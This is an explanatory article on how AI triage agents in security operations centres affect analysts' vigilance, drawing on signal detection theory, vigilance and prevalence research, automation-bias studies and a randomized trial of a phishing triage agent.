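# Keeping security analysts attentive when AI does the first reading: vigilance, routine manual work and the measurement of monitoring

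## What security analysts do, and what changes when AI reads the alerts first

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to the ones it finds. Some organisations staff their own, and others buy the service from an outside company. Most of the work starts from alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity may be an attack. The large majority turn out to be harmless, so analysts spend much of their time ruling out attacks.

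Many SOCs now have an AI system read their alerts first. The analysts then supervise a tool that is usually right, and have to notice the rare cases when it is wrong. People do this poorly over long periods. Managers still have to keep their analysts able to catch these errors, and assessors have to find out whether they can.

### One alert, from detection to closure

*The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) divides SOC work into five stages: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to real threats. An alert about remote-control software shows how these stages connect. Support staff use programs such as AnyDesk to take over a colleague's screen, and attackers use them to keep control of a machine. Magonia's blog post *What Framing Security Alerts as a Binary True or False Positive* describes a monitoring company whose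 detection rule fires whenever AnyDesk appears. One of its customers uses AnyDesk for ordinary IT work, but another uses a rival product, so an analyst would need to find out why AnyDesk was on one of that customer's laptops.

Suppose the rule fires at that second customer. The alert goes to the SIEM (security information and event management platform), the analysts' main console. A SIEM gathers log records from across a network and checks them against rules and a baseline of normal activity, according to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), government guidance from Australia, the United States and other countries. Analysts work through its queue of alerts and search the logs behind them.

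Many SOCs also run a SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response). It carries out playbooks, which are predefined sets of actions for a given kind of event: quarantine the laptop, block its traffic, revoke its user's credentials. A badly configured playbook can mistake normal behaviour for an attack and cut off people who are doing their jobs. For that reason the guidance calls SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team. (Analysts also use "playbook" for written instructions that a person follows.)

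If no playbook settles the matter, the alert reaches a tier 1 analyst, typically a junior, for triage: the first examination, which ends in closing the alert as harmless or passing it on. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *'Give Me Structure'*, sorted the evidence that analysts use into four kinds. In the AnyDesk case the analyst would check

- relevance: whether this kind of alert matters for this customer at all;
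- additional alerts: whether the rule has fired here before, and what else fired around the same time;
- context: how this laptop normally behaves, and whether the help desk had a session open;
- attack evidence: any sign of who connected, and whether they got anywhere.

If the help desk was trying out the program, the analyst closes the alert. If nobody can explain the program, the analyst escalates the alert to tier 2, which investigates incidents. It may then go to tier 3, which does forensic work and hunts for attacks that no tool has reported.

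The quality of triage depends a good deal on how the analyst approaches it. Kersten and colleagues had ten tier 1 analysts at a Dutch commercial SOC classify real alerts, some with a structured procedure built on those four kinds of evidence and some in their usual way. The analysts with the procedure were 2.5 times more likely to reach an accurate assessment. The sample was small and came from one SOC, but a gap that size suggests that triage is a skill, which analysts could lose if they stop doing it.

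### Hits, misses and false alarms

An AI triage agent takes over much of the tier 1 job by gathering evidence on an alert and judging whether it is malicious. Suppose a SOC receives 3,000 alerts in a day, 10 of them from real attacks. Its AI flags 100 alerts as malicious, including 9 of the 10 real ones, and clears the other 2,900 as harmless, including the remaining real one.

| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
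|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the alert | 9 hits | 91 false alarms | 100 |
| AI clears the alert | 1 miss | 2,899 correct rejections | 2,900 |
| Total | 10 | 2,990 | 3,000 |

The names in the cells come from signal detection theory, the standard account in psychology of how an observer tells a signal from noise. Security staff usually call a hit a true positive, a false alarm a false positive, a miss a false negative and a correct rejection a true negative. The hit rate is the share of real attacks that the AI flagged as attacks, 9 out of 10 or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless alerts that it flagged as attacks, 91 out of 2,990 or about 3%. The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged alerts that are harmless, which is 91 out of 100 or 91%.

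"Harmless" is a broad label. An alert about AnyDesk at a customer who uses it every day is a correct detection of something permitted, while other alerts report things that never happened. Failed attack attempts are harder still to classify. Yang, Chen and colleagues used three categories for the alerts of one working SOC in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*. Two SOCs can therefore report very different false-alarm rates for the same alerts if they define a false alarm differently.

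Prevalence is the share of examined items that are real attacks. It is 0.33% for the whole day's alerts, 9% among the flagged ones and 0.03% among the cleared ones. These numbers are probably too high. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), who surveyed the research in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite the measurement by Yang and colleagues as linking only about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks. At that rate, 3,000 alerts a day would contain one real attack roughly every three days. Low prevalence also explains why a false-alarm rate of only 3% still produces ten false alarms for every hit, since almost all the alerts are harmless.

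Hit and false-alarm rates together reflect two separate properties of whoever is judging, human or machine. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the judge tells attacks from harmless items. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the judge demands before calling something an attack. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

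c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For the AI in the table, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.03) is about −1.87, which gives a d′ of about 3.2 and a c of about 0.3. A d′ of zero would mean the AI was guessing, and a c above zero means it leans towards answering "harmless".

Adjusting the tool can change its criterion without changing d′. If the SOC raises the hit rate to 99% only by relaxing the criterion, the false-alarm rate rises to about 20%, on the theory's usual assumption that evidence for both kinds of alert follows normal curves of equal spread. The AI would then flag some 600 harmless alerts a day, up from 91. Likewise, an analyst whose hit rate falls late in a shift may have become worse at recognising attacks or only more reluctant to flag them, and the two problems need different remedies.

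### Three ways of working with the AI

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI collects the evidence and proposes a verdict, but the alert stays open until an analyst accepts or rejects it. In November 2026 Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, previewed a product of this kind called AlertZero, which investigates alerts and proposes responses with supporting evidence (Daws, 2026, *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams*). Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, studied 892 posts about AI language models from security forums on Reddit. One senior analyst there described a similar set-up, in which the average time to triage an alert fell from around 45 minutes to under two. That is enough time to read a verdict but probably not to redo the investigation behind it, so analysts may defer to the AI.

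Alternatively, the AI closes the alerts it judges harmless and people see the rest. In SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026), Mike Nichols of Elastic says the defining goal for a modern SOC is that only validated threats reach analysts. A Reddit poster quoted by Nath and colleagues described a narrower version, in which the AI handles high-volume, low-impact alerts and a person evaluates only the outliers. If the AI mistakenly closes an alert about a real attack, nobody notices unless someone goes looking or the attack is discovered some other way.

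In the most permissive arrangement, the AI acts and people audit its actions afterwards. In July 2026 the security company Blackpoint Cyber launched an agent that acts on its own to contain high-confidence threats to user accounts, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). A security chief in the Reddit posts described a system that isolates machines and disables suspicious accounts. False alarms do immediate damage in this arrangement, as they do with a bad playbook, but people tend to notice them because a locked-out employee complains. Missed threats are no easier to notice than before.

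A SOC can use all three for different classes of alert, so a manager or assessor needs to ask about each class separately.

### How common each one is

Most adoption figures come from companies with an interest in them. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, runs two large yearly surveys that vendors sponsor. The first, reported in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), drew 444 responses. It found that 79% of respondents' SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow, and 43% used them outside one.

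The other, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), reported that 78% of 536 respondents actively used AI in security, up from 50% a year earlier. Every respondent's organisation was already implementing AI or planning to, so the 78% overstates use across the field. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, and SANS Institute (2026) lists fourteen sponsors, including Google and Microsoft.

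Two surveys come from vendors of AI triage agents. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) describes Prophet Security's survey of 250 respondents, in which 40% were running AI in their SOC and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026), from November 2026, reports on a survey by Dropzone AI in which 39% had the technology in full production. The questions differ, but both figures are close to Crowley's 36%. About two in five SOCs seem to have made AI a settled part of the work, with many more trying it out.

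Analysts who use AI do not necessarily have it read the alerts, though. Of the 373 Reddit posts that touched on adoption, Nath and colleagues counted 54% from people using the tools, 33% from people evaluating them and 13% from people doing neither. Among the posts about adopted uses, 28% concerned writing scripts and queries, 26% reports and documentation, and only 18% triage and incident response. The researchers could not verify who wrote the posts, and people who post about new tools are probably keener on them than most. The posts also stop in September 2025, and active use was rising, from 27% of adoption posts in the year to September 2024 to 58% after that, so the share for triage may well be higher by now.

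Another vendor survey, Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), comes closest to matching the three arrangements for how much the AI may do alone. In it, 70% of respondents said that the AI in their SOC acts only with human approval, and 13% said that it only recommends. Both are versions of "the AI drafts and a person decides", so that arrangement covers roughly five in six respondents. Another 14% let the AI act independently. Among security chiefs, 18% said their AI acts independently and 5% said it only recommends, compared with 9% and 27% of threat analysts. An assessor would do well to ask the analysts.

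Other evidence also suggests that full autonomy is rare. In Bromiley's survey, 7% of AI users called their deployment fully autonomous. Nath and colleagues found five posts that described handing whole classes of routine work to the AI.

The share of SOCs that let AI close harmless alerts is the hardest to estimate, because none of these surveys asks about it directly. The closest figure is Dropzone's, reported by Kelly, that 39% use AI for autonomous investigations, but an AI can investigate alone and still leave a person to close the alert. Bromiley asked about confidence rather than practice, and found that 37% of respondents were confident in AI triage without human involvement and 30% in AI confirmation that a threat is real. It is a little odd that the first figure is higher, because both tasks require judging whether a threat is real, and a SOC that doesn't trust AI to confirm threats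 has no obvious reason to trust it to clear alerts.

Few teams can tell how often that "no" is wrong. Only 25% in Bromiley's survey track recall, also called the hit rate. The rest may know how much time the AI saves them, but they don't keep count of the attacks it misses.

### A budget of 240 examinations

The SOC in the earlier example receives 3,000 alerts a day, which is a large organisation's load. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts the figure for enterprises at more than 3,000, while the median in Prophet Security's survey was roughly 100. The SOC's analysts have a combined 40 hours a day to examine alerts, for example five people working eight-hour shifts with no other duties. At 10 minutes per alert, they can examine 240 a day.

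Reading every alert by hand would take 500 hours. Without the AI, these analysts would examine 8% of the alerts. Leaving alerts unread is probably common. In a vendor survey that Kelly reports, 55% of alerts are never investigated, and only 2% of organisations fully investigate all of them. The AI should therefore be compared with a queue that people leave mostly unread, and a 90% hit rate is a large improvement on that.

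Analysts examine the 100 flagged alerts first, which leaves 140 examinations for everything else, including the 2,900 cleared alerts. If they drew all 140 at random from the cleared alerts, they would come across the missed attack on about one day in twenty. They would still have to recognise it, in an alert that looks like the other 139 and is marked "harmless".

The flagged pile is difficult in a different way. The AI is correct on 97% of the day's alerts but wrong on 91 of the 100 it flags. An analyst working through those 100 has to overrule the AI about nine times out of ten without dismissing the nine real attacks out of habit. In the cleared pile, the AI is wrong on one alert in 2,900, and analysts are tempted to agree with it every time. How can they stay able to catch both the one attack the AI cleared and the errors among the 100 alerts it flagged?

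## Why people miss rare attacks as a watch goes on

During the Second World War, British radar operators who watched for submarines began to miss them after about half an hour. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he built a laboratory version of the job called the clock test. A pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, and at random moments made a double jump of two steps at once. Observers watched for two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw one. The double jumps were easy to see, but correct detections fell by 10% in the first half hour, as Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) recount in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*.

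People become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It usually begins within 15 minutes, and can begin within eight in demanding tasks. Security analysts also wait for rare signals whose timing they can't control, so we might expect the same decline in them, but few researchers have tested this. Guidetti and colleagues searched for tasks that imitate monitoring a security console and found three, all from US Air Force research.

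### Simulated cyber defence

Lindsey McIntire and colleagues built the first of these tasks. Twenty military and civilian cyber defenders each completed four 40-minute sessions. They memorised three suspicious pairs of IP address (the number that identifies a machine on a network) and port (the number that identifies a service on that machine), and pressed a button when one appeared. At the same time, they watched a graph of network traffic and reported when it crossed a red line. Their performance began to fall in under 20 minutes. Guidetti and colleagues doubt that the result applies to real network defence, because the task left out eight of the eleven core skills that the US Department of Defense requires its network defenders to have.

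*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) reports the most detailed experiment. Its 24 volunteers came from an Air Force base and the surrounding area. Each watched two columns of IP addresses and ports, six rows deep. New entries appeared at the top at fixed intervals and pushed the old ones down. If the newest entry in a column matched one already below it, that was a signal, and the volunteer had three seconds to press the space bar. After 15 minutes of practice with feedback, they did the task for 40 minutes without feedback.

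The researchers varied how often the display updated (8 or 16 times a minute) and what share of the updates contained a signal (5% or 20%). Six people worked under each combination. The table gives the share of signals they detected in each ten-minute period.

| Updates and signals | Minutes 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, rare signals | 88% | 96% | 96% | 75% |
| Slow, frequent signals | 96% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
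| Fast, rare signals | 60% | 60% | 58% | 44% |
| Fast, frequent signals | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| All volunteers | 80% | 81% | 80% | 69% |

Average detection held at about 80% for half an hour and then dropped to 69%, whereas detection among Mackworth's observers had declined from early on. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that their volunteers, who were well paid and believed the work mattered to the Air Force, kept up their performance through effort until they no longer could.

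The update rate had a larger effect than time on watch. Volunteers detected 89% of signals at the slow rate and 66% at the fast one, and in pilot tests people couldn't do the task effectively at 24 updates a minute or more. Volunteers also detected 83% of signals when signals were frequent, compared with 72% when they were rare.

The groups were very small, though. In the slow condition with rare signals, the six volunteers had only 24 signals to detect between them in each period, so the drop from 96% to 75% amounts to five more missed signals. The group with fast updates and frequent signals didn't decline at all. The overall fall is statistically sound, but the experiment can't establish which conditions cause it.

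A newer simulation came out differently. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, tested 25 people from an Australian security research cooperative and a state government's pool of trainee network analysts. On average the men had 6.4 years of experience in security and the women 5.0. The task, whose initials stand for Western Australian Cyber Defense Task, fills three screens at once:

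- On the left are 16 icons for honeyfiles, which are decoy documents that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. An icon flickers when someone tampers with its file, and the analyst reports it.
- In the centre is a queue of alerts. The analyst rates each one against a priority list learned beforehand.
- On the right are charts that count alerts by IP address. The analyst reports any address whose count passes a threshold.

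All 25 people did the task twice, for an hour each time. In one session all the settings stayed at their hardest level, and in the other they started easy and became steadily harder. Performance improved over the hour for 24 people when the difficulty was constant, and fell for most people only when the task became harder.

Guidetti and colleagues treat the second result as evidence that the task measures vigilance. But people do worse when a task gets harder, whether or not they are tired, so the session that held difficulty constant is the better test of the effect of time. That session showed no decrement. The participants saw a demonstration but had no training period like the one Sawyer and colleagues gave, so the improvement may partly reflect practice, which could have hidden some fatigue. Even so, this is the only one of the simulations in which experienced security staff worked through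 a queue of alerts, and an hour of it did not noticeably tire them.

### Why attention might decline

Psychologists disagree about what causes the decrement. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) reviews most of the main theories. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed another in 2013, that the feeling of effort reflects the value of whatever else a person could be doing.

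| Explanation | Why detection falls | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Constant judging uses up a limited supply of mental energy | Heavier load makes the fall steeper; stray thoughts become rarer |
| Underload and mind-wandering | The work is so monotonous that attention drifts to other things | A more engaging task reduces the fall; stray thoughts become more common |
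| Weakening control | The supply of attention stays the same, but people lose control over where it goes | Stray thoughts become more common, and do harm only if the task needs full attention |
| Forgone activities | The longer people work, the more attractive the alternatives seem | Higher stakes, or fewer tempting alternatives, reduce the fall |

Sawyer and colleagues' results fit depletion fairly well. Detection was worse at the faster pace, and the volunteers rated the work as demanding, particularly in mental effort and time pressure. Measurements of blood flow in the brain during long watches also support depletion. But people report more stray thoughts the longer they keep watch, which is hard to explain if the energy for thinking is running out.

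Underload explains why people's minds wander during a watch, but it has more trouble explaining why watching takes effort. If watching for rare signals were merely dull, people wouldn't find it so tiring. Thomson and colleagues try to explain both with their theory of weakening control. They assume that people's minds drift to their own concerns by default, and that staying on a task takes continuous control, which weakens with time. On an easy task, people can drift a little without missing anything.

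The cause affects what a manager should do. Depletion calls for rest or a lighter load, while underload calls for more varied work, which a tired analyst might find even harder. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and more than one of these processes may affect the same person.

### Worse judgement or a stricter criterion

When an analyst's hit rate falls late in a shift, either sensitivity (d′) has dropped or the criterion (c) has become stricter.

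Suppose an analyst is working through the 100 alerts that the AI flagged in the earlier example, 9 of which are real attacks. Early in the shift, the analyst recognises 90% of the attacks and wrongly escalates 10% of the harmless alerts, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. Late in the shift, the analyst recognises only 80% of the attacks.

- If the false-alarm rate is still 10%, d′ has fallen to about 2.1. The analyst has become worse at recognising attacks.
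- If the false-alarm rate has dropped to about 4%, d′ is unchanged. The analyst has only become more reluctant to escalate.

At either rate, the SOC misses about one more attack for every 100 flagged alerts. In the second case it also makes about five fewer needless escalations, so the analyst may look more efficient. Rest or a lighter load might restore lost sensitivity, but a stricter criterion calls for a different remedy, such as feedback on missed attacks or a clear instruction about how much doubt justifies an escalation.

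Researchers long held that sensitivity falls mainly in fast tasks where people must compare each item with something held in memory. Critics reply that many of the experiments can't show this, because the observers raised hardly any false alarms. In Sawyer and colleagues' experiment, for example, false alarms stayed below 1%, so the researchers left them out of the analysis. The hit rate fell from 80% to 69%. If the false-alarm rate started at 1%, a fall to about 0.4% would have been enough to keep sensitivity (d′) the same. That is a difference of one key press or less per person in ten minutes, which is too small to measure reliably with 24 people.

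Tasks with more false alarms are easier to interpret, and results from several of them suggest a shift in criterion, meaning that people become less willing to report a target. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues in which professional airport screeners inspected X-ray images for four one-hour blocks. After the first hour, the screeners found fewer threats, but they also raised fewer false alarms and decided faster. If they had only become worse at telling threats from harmless bags, false alarms would probably not have fallen.

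### Rare attacks are hard to find even for a fresh observer

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, however rested they are. Unlike the vigilance decrement, this prevalence effect does not require performance to decline over time. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

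A follow-up study, whose summary Schneier quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, tested whether people were just answering "nothing there" too quickly. When 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search contained a target, the searchers' criterion moved the opposite way from when targets are rare and they raised more false alarms, but they did not answer faster. Haste therefore can't be the whole explanation. In the model that came out of this work, people searching for rare targets give up on an image sooner and want more evidence before reporting a target, while their d′ stays about the same.

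The effect appears with surveillance video as well as X-ray images. A researcher at Carnegie Mellon University had people watch simulated video from several surveillance cameras, according to the university's news release, *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*. When only two threats appeared in two hours, people missed about 45% of them. The miss rate fell to 25% when threats were more frequent.

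The experiment closest to security work, Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human* (2018), tested how the rarity of malicious messages affects people's ability to spot them. As the security company Kaspersky describes it, 33 students handled email in which 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages carried malware. The rarer the malicious messages were, the worse the students did at spotting them, and the relationship was closer to logarithmic than linear. If that holds at lower rates, a drop from 1% to 0.1% would reduce detection about as much as a drop from 10% to 1%. But a study of 33 students is limited evidence for extending the curve below 1%, where most alert queues fall.

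Becoming stricter when attacks are rare is partly sensible. Let p be the prevalence. Someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and who counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, should call an item an attack only if the evidence is at least

(1 − p) / p

times as likely to come from an attack as from a harmless event. Among the flagged alerts in the example, where 9 in 100 are real, the ratio is about 10. Among the cleared alerts, where 1 in 2,900 is real, it is 2,899. An analyst who applied that standard would dismiss nearly everything in the cleared pile, and would nearly always be correct.

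A needless escalation takes some of a colleague's time, while a missed attack can do the organisation great harm. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, the required ratio for cleared alerts drops from 2,899 to about 3. Analysts who adjust to how often they see attacks, and not to the harm a miss would do, will therefore be far too strict about what they escalate.

Sawyer and colleagues describe how attackers could exploit this effect with a "prevalence denial attack", in which an intruder floods a network with activity that triggers detection tools but is easy for people to recognise as harmless. Real attacks then make up a smaller share of the queue, so analysts are more likely to miss the intruder's real attack. An AI triage agent that clears such alerts correctly would remove most of the flood from the analysts' queue. In the example, triage raises prevalence from 0.33% to 9% in the flagged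 pile but lowers it to 0.03% in the cleared pile, about a thirtieth of the lowest prevalence that Sawyer and Hancock tested.

### Time on task at airports and in breast screening

Airports offer a good test of the laboratory results, because many of them measure detection continuously. Their X-ray systems insert pictures of fictional threats into images of real bags, record whether the screener catches them, and show the screener the result immediately. In 2016, Meuter and Lacherez used such records from one airport to follow screeners for up to 30 minutes. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. At lower rates, it stayed level.

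In a four-month study by Buser and colleagues, 22 screeners at an international airport inspected cabin baggage for up to 60 minutes at a stretch, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes or so. The two groups caught almost the same share of fictional threats, 85.5% and 85.7%. In the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when the load was high, which was true of about 15% of the images. Differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time, load, date and hour of the day combined.

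A much larger study did find a decline under ordinary conditions. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 test images seen by 1,482 screeners at a European airport. Detection fell during sessions of about 20 minutes, and more steeply under high load. The fall was small compared with the differences between screeners, and a sample as small as Buser and colleagues' could easily have missed it. It was the same size at the noisy checkpoint as in a quiet room away from passengers.

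Screeners also became faster in both of these studies. Buser and colleagues argue that depletion can't explain this, since people running out of mental energy should slow down. They also reject underload, because a shortage of stimulation should do most harm when there are few images to look at. They prefer a theory by Rubinstein, in which people unconsciously save effort by spending less time on each image the longer they work, and so report fewer threats.

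Their case against underload is weaker than their case against depletion, because one version of underload theory, as summarized by Guidetti and colleagues, allows the decrement to grow as a task becomes more demanding. Saving effort does fit the airport data, though, and a similar saving is possible in triage, where an analyst can always check one fewer source of evidence before closing an alert.

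The largest study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found no loss of detection. It followed 360 specialists who examined the mammograms of more than a million women in England, about 1% of whom had cancer. The specialists set their own pace and took breaks when they chose. Over runs of up to 200 women, which took most of them more than two hours, the share of cancers they found did not change. They asked fewer women back for further tests as a run went on, 4.66% at the start and 3.24% at the end, and the time they spent on each woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

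Taylor-Phillips and colleagues interpret this as a stricter criterion with unchanged d′. The shift did no measurable harm, perhaps because the specialists began by recalling so many doubtful cases that the ones they later dropped were almost all harmless. In Norway, a similar shift seems to have reduced detections. Over the first 100 cases in a session, false alarms fell by 19%, but the number of cancers found also fell by 5%. The comparison is rough because the Norwegian figures leave out cancers that screening missed, and radiologists may have put off difficult cases until later. Still, whether a stricter criterion reduces detections depends on how much the observers were flagging to begin with. Some tightening by the afternoon is therefore safer in a SOC whose analysts escalate every doubtful alert in the morning than in one that already escalates sparingly.

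All of these people either had some control over when they stopped or worked in short sessions. Buser and colleagues' screeners could end a session when they felt tired, and the mammogram specialists chose their own breaks. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who have to keep going. The screeners also had help that most analysts lack. Fictional threats were added to about 2% of the images that Buser and colleagues' long-session group inspected, which made threats much more common, and the screeners learned at once whether they had missed one.

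### How much of this applies to triage

The laboratory cyber tasks differ from triage in ways that probably exaggerate the effect of time. Sawyer and colleagues' volunteers needed no security knowledge and had no control over the pace, and signals appeared in at least 5% of updates. Even at the slow rate, they judged 8 items a minute, or 480 an hour. An analyst who spends 10 minutes on each alert judges 6 an hour. One who only reads the AI's verdict, at two minutes an alert, judges 30 an hour, which is still fewer than the mammogram specialists. Detection fell most clearly at high load in the airport studies, so a steep decline within the first hour of ordinary triage seems unlikely.

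Alerts are not directly comparable with X-ray images because one alert can require a dozen separate judgements about logs, accounts and earlier events, so counting alerts understates the work. Triage is also more varied than watching a pointer, and Sawyer and colleagues note that performance on complex tasks with diverse parts sometimes declines little or not at all over time. Montañez, Golob and Xu (2020), in *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, consider it an open question whether laboratory findings on vigilance hold in offices, where people often face a heavy workload and stress rather than boredom.

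An AI triage agent may take away some of that variety. Analysts who used to search several systems for evidence now read one written verdict after another, most in a similar form. This makes the work more like a laboratory vigilance task, so results from analysts who investigate by hand may no longer apply.

The prevalence effect is the more immediate concern because it is present from the first alert of the day. It should be most severe among the cleared alerts, where an analyst could examine 140 a day for weeks without finding a real attack. A break after half an hour would not reduce it.

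The experiments also did not measure how well someone detects attacks in the tenth hour of a shift. The simulated cyber tasks lasted an hour at most, and Ghylin and colleagues' laboratory study of screeners lasted four hours. Research on US Air Force cyber defenders, cited by Guidetti and colleagues, found that they often worked up to 10.5 hours a day with minimal rest.

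## Why analysts defer to an AI that is usually right

Analysts would miss some attacks even without AI, because they get tired and attacks are rare. An AI verdict of "harmless" gives them a further reason not to look closely, since nearly every such verdict is correct and checking it takes time. Psychologists use the term automation complacency for checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, and automation bias for following its recommendation instead of examining the evidence oneself.

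Suppose the AI clears the AnyDesk alert and explains that the help desk was connected to the laptop. One analyst doesn't open the alert because the AI has been right all month, which may be complacency. Another opens it, reads the explanation and agrees without checking the help desk's records, which is automation bias. If the person connected was an intruder, both analysts miss the attack.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people direct their attention. Both occur in experts as well as novices. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and training or instructions don't prevent automation bias. Hiring experienced analysts and warning them about the AI is therefore unlikely to be enough.

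Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they act on a wrong recommendation. In the example SOC, an analyst could miss a real threat among the 2,900 cleared alerts or act on a false alarm among the 100 flagged ones.

### Constant reliability and competing tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes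 for others.

After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures. Some of them had a system that performed poorly throughout, so high reliability can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people settle on how much to check a system and reconsider only when its performance changes. An AI triage agent that performs the same way for weeks would give analysts little reason to change how much they check it.

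When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability. They were therefore able to do the monitoring, but probably gave it too little attention when they also had to steer and manage fuel. This distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement, which appears even when people have nothing to do but watch. Analysts usually have reports to write and incidents to investigate as well, although they can often finish one job before starting the next, which a pilot can't. (The competing tasks in the simulator were manual ones, so manual work may help analysts only if they do it at a separate time.)

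### Microsoft's trial with professional analysts

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how an AI's verdicts affect security analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent in the trial. The participants were 167 professional analysts from outside the company, about a quarter of whom had less than a year's experience. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, with no chance to go back and change an answer. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

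- The 52 people in the control group saw the emails in random order and did not know about the AI.
- The 56 people in the "aware" group saw the AI's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation. The emails that the AI called malicious came first.
- The 59 people in the "blind" group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts or any mention of AI.

The agent made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, so Bono planted some. To create a miss, Bono changed a malicious email's verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation written for a similar harmless email. Bono created false alarms from harmless emails in much the same way. Each analyst's queue contained one planted miss and one planted false alarm, plus four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the AI's "malicious" verdicts and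 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, which matched the queue exactly.

The table shows how often analysts in the control and aware groups called each kind of email malicious.

| Email and AI verdict | Control group | Aware group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 35% | 14% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 83% | 54% |

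When the AI wrongly labelled attacks "not malicious", analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of them, compared with 17% in the control group. False "malicious" verdicts had little effect. In the aware group, 54% accepted them, while 48% of the control group made the same mistake unprompted. Bono concludes that analysts do not accept the AI's "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny.

The AI's explanations may account for some of the difference. In Bono's examples, the explanation for a malicious email points to a suspicious link, which an analyst can inspect. For a harmless email, the AI mostly reports that it found nothing wrong, so to disagree, an analyst has to find something the AI did not mention.

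Each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, so these percentages are imprecise. The misses come from about 26 of 56 analysts in one group and 9 of 52 in the other. With groups this small, the true increase in misses could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points. The change in false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from a 13-point decrease to a 25-point increase, so the trial doesn't rule out a fair amount of rubber-stamping of false alarms too.

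The order of the emails is a more serious problem. For the aware group, the planted miss was among the last 20 emails and the other 19 were harmless, while for the control group it could be anywhere in the queue. Attacks made up 5% of those last 20 emails and 20% of the whole queue, so the prevalence effect might have caused some of the extra misses. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its results could have settled the question. Bono uses this group to work out where the productivity gains came from, but does not report how many of the planted misses it caught.

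### The productivity gains

The largest gains come when analysts examine only the emails that the AI flags. Bono estimated these gains by combining the aware group's answers on flagged emails with the AI's verdicts on the rest. If 12% of emails are malicious and the AI makes no errors, analysts would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. If 20% are malicious and the AI is wrong as often as it was in the trial, they would find 3.1 times as many.

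In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from no longer reading the cleared emails, and the other 17% from seeing the AI's verdicts and explanations. With the less accurate AI, precision (the share of emails flagged as malicious that are malicious) rises from 42% to 88%, and the hit rate doesn't clearly change. Much of this rise comes from the set-up, because analysts can't raise a false alarm about an email they never see.

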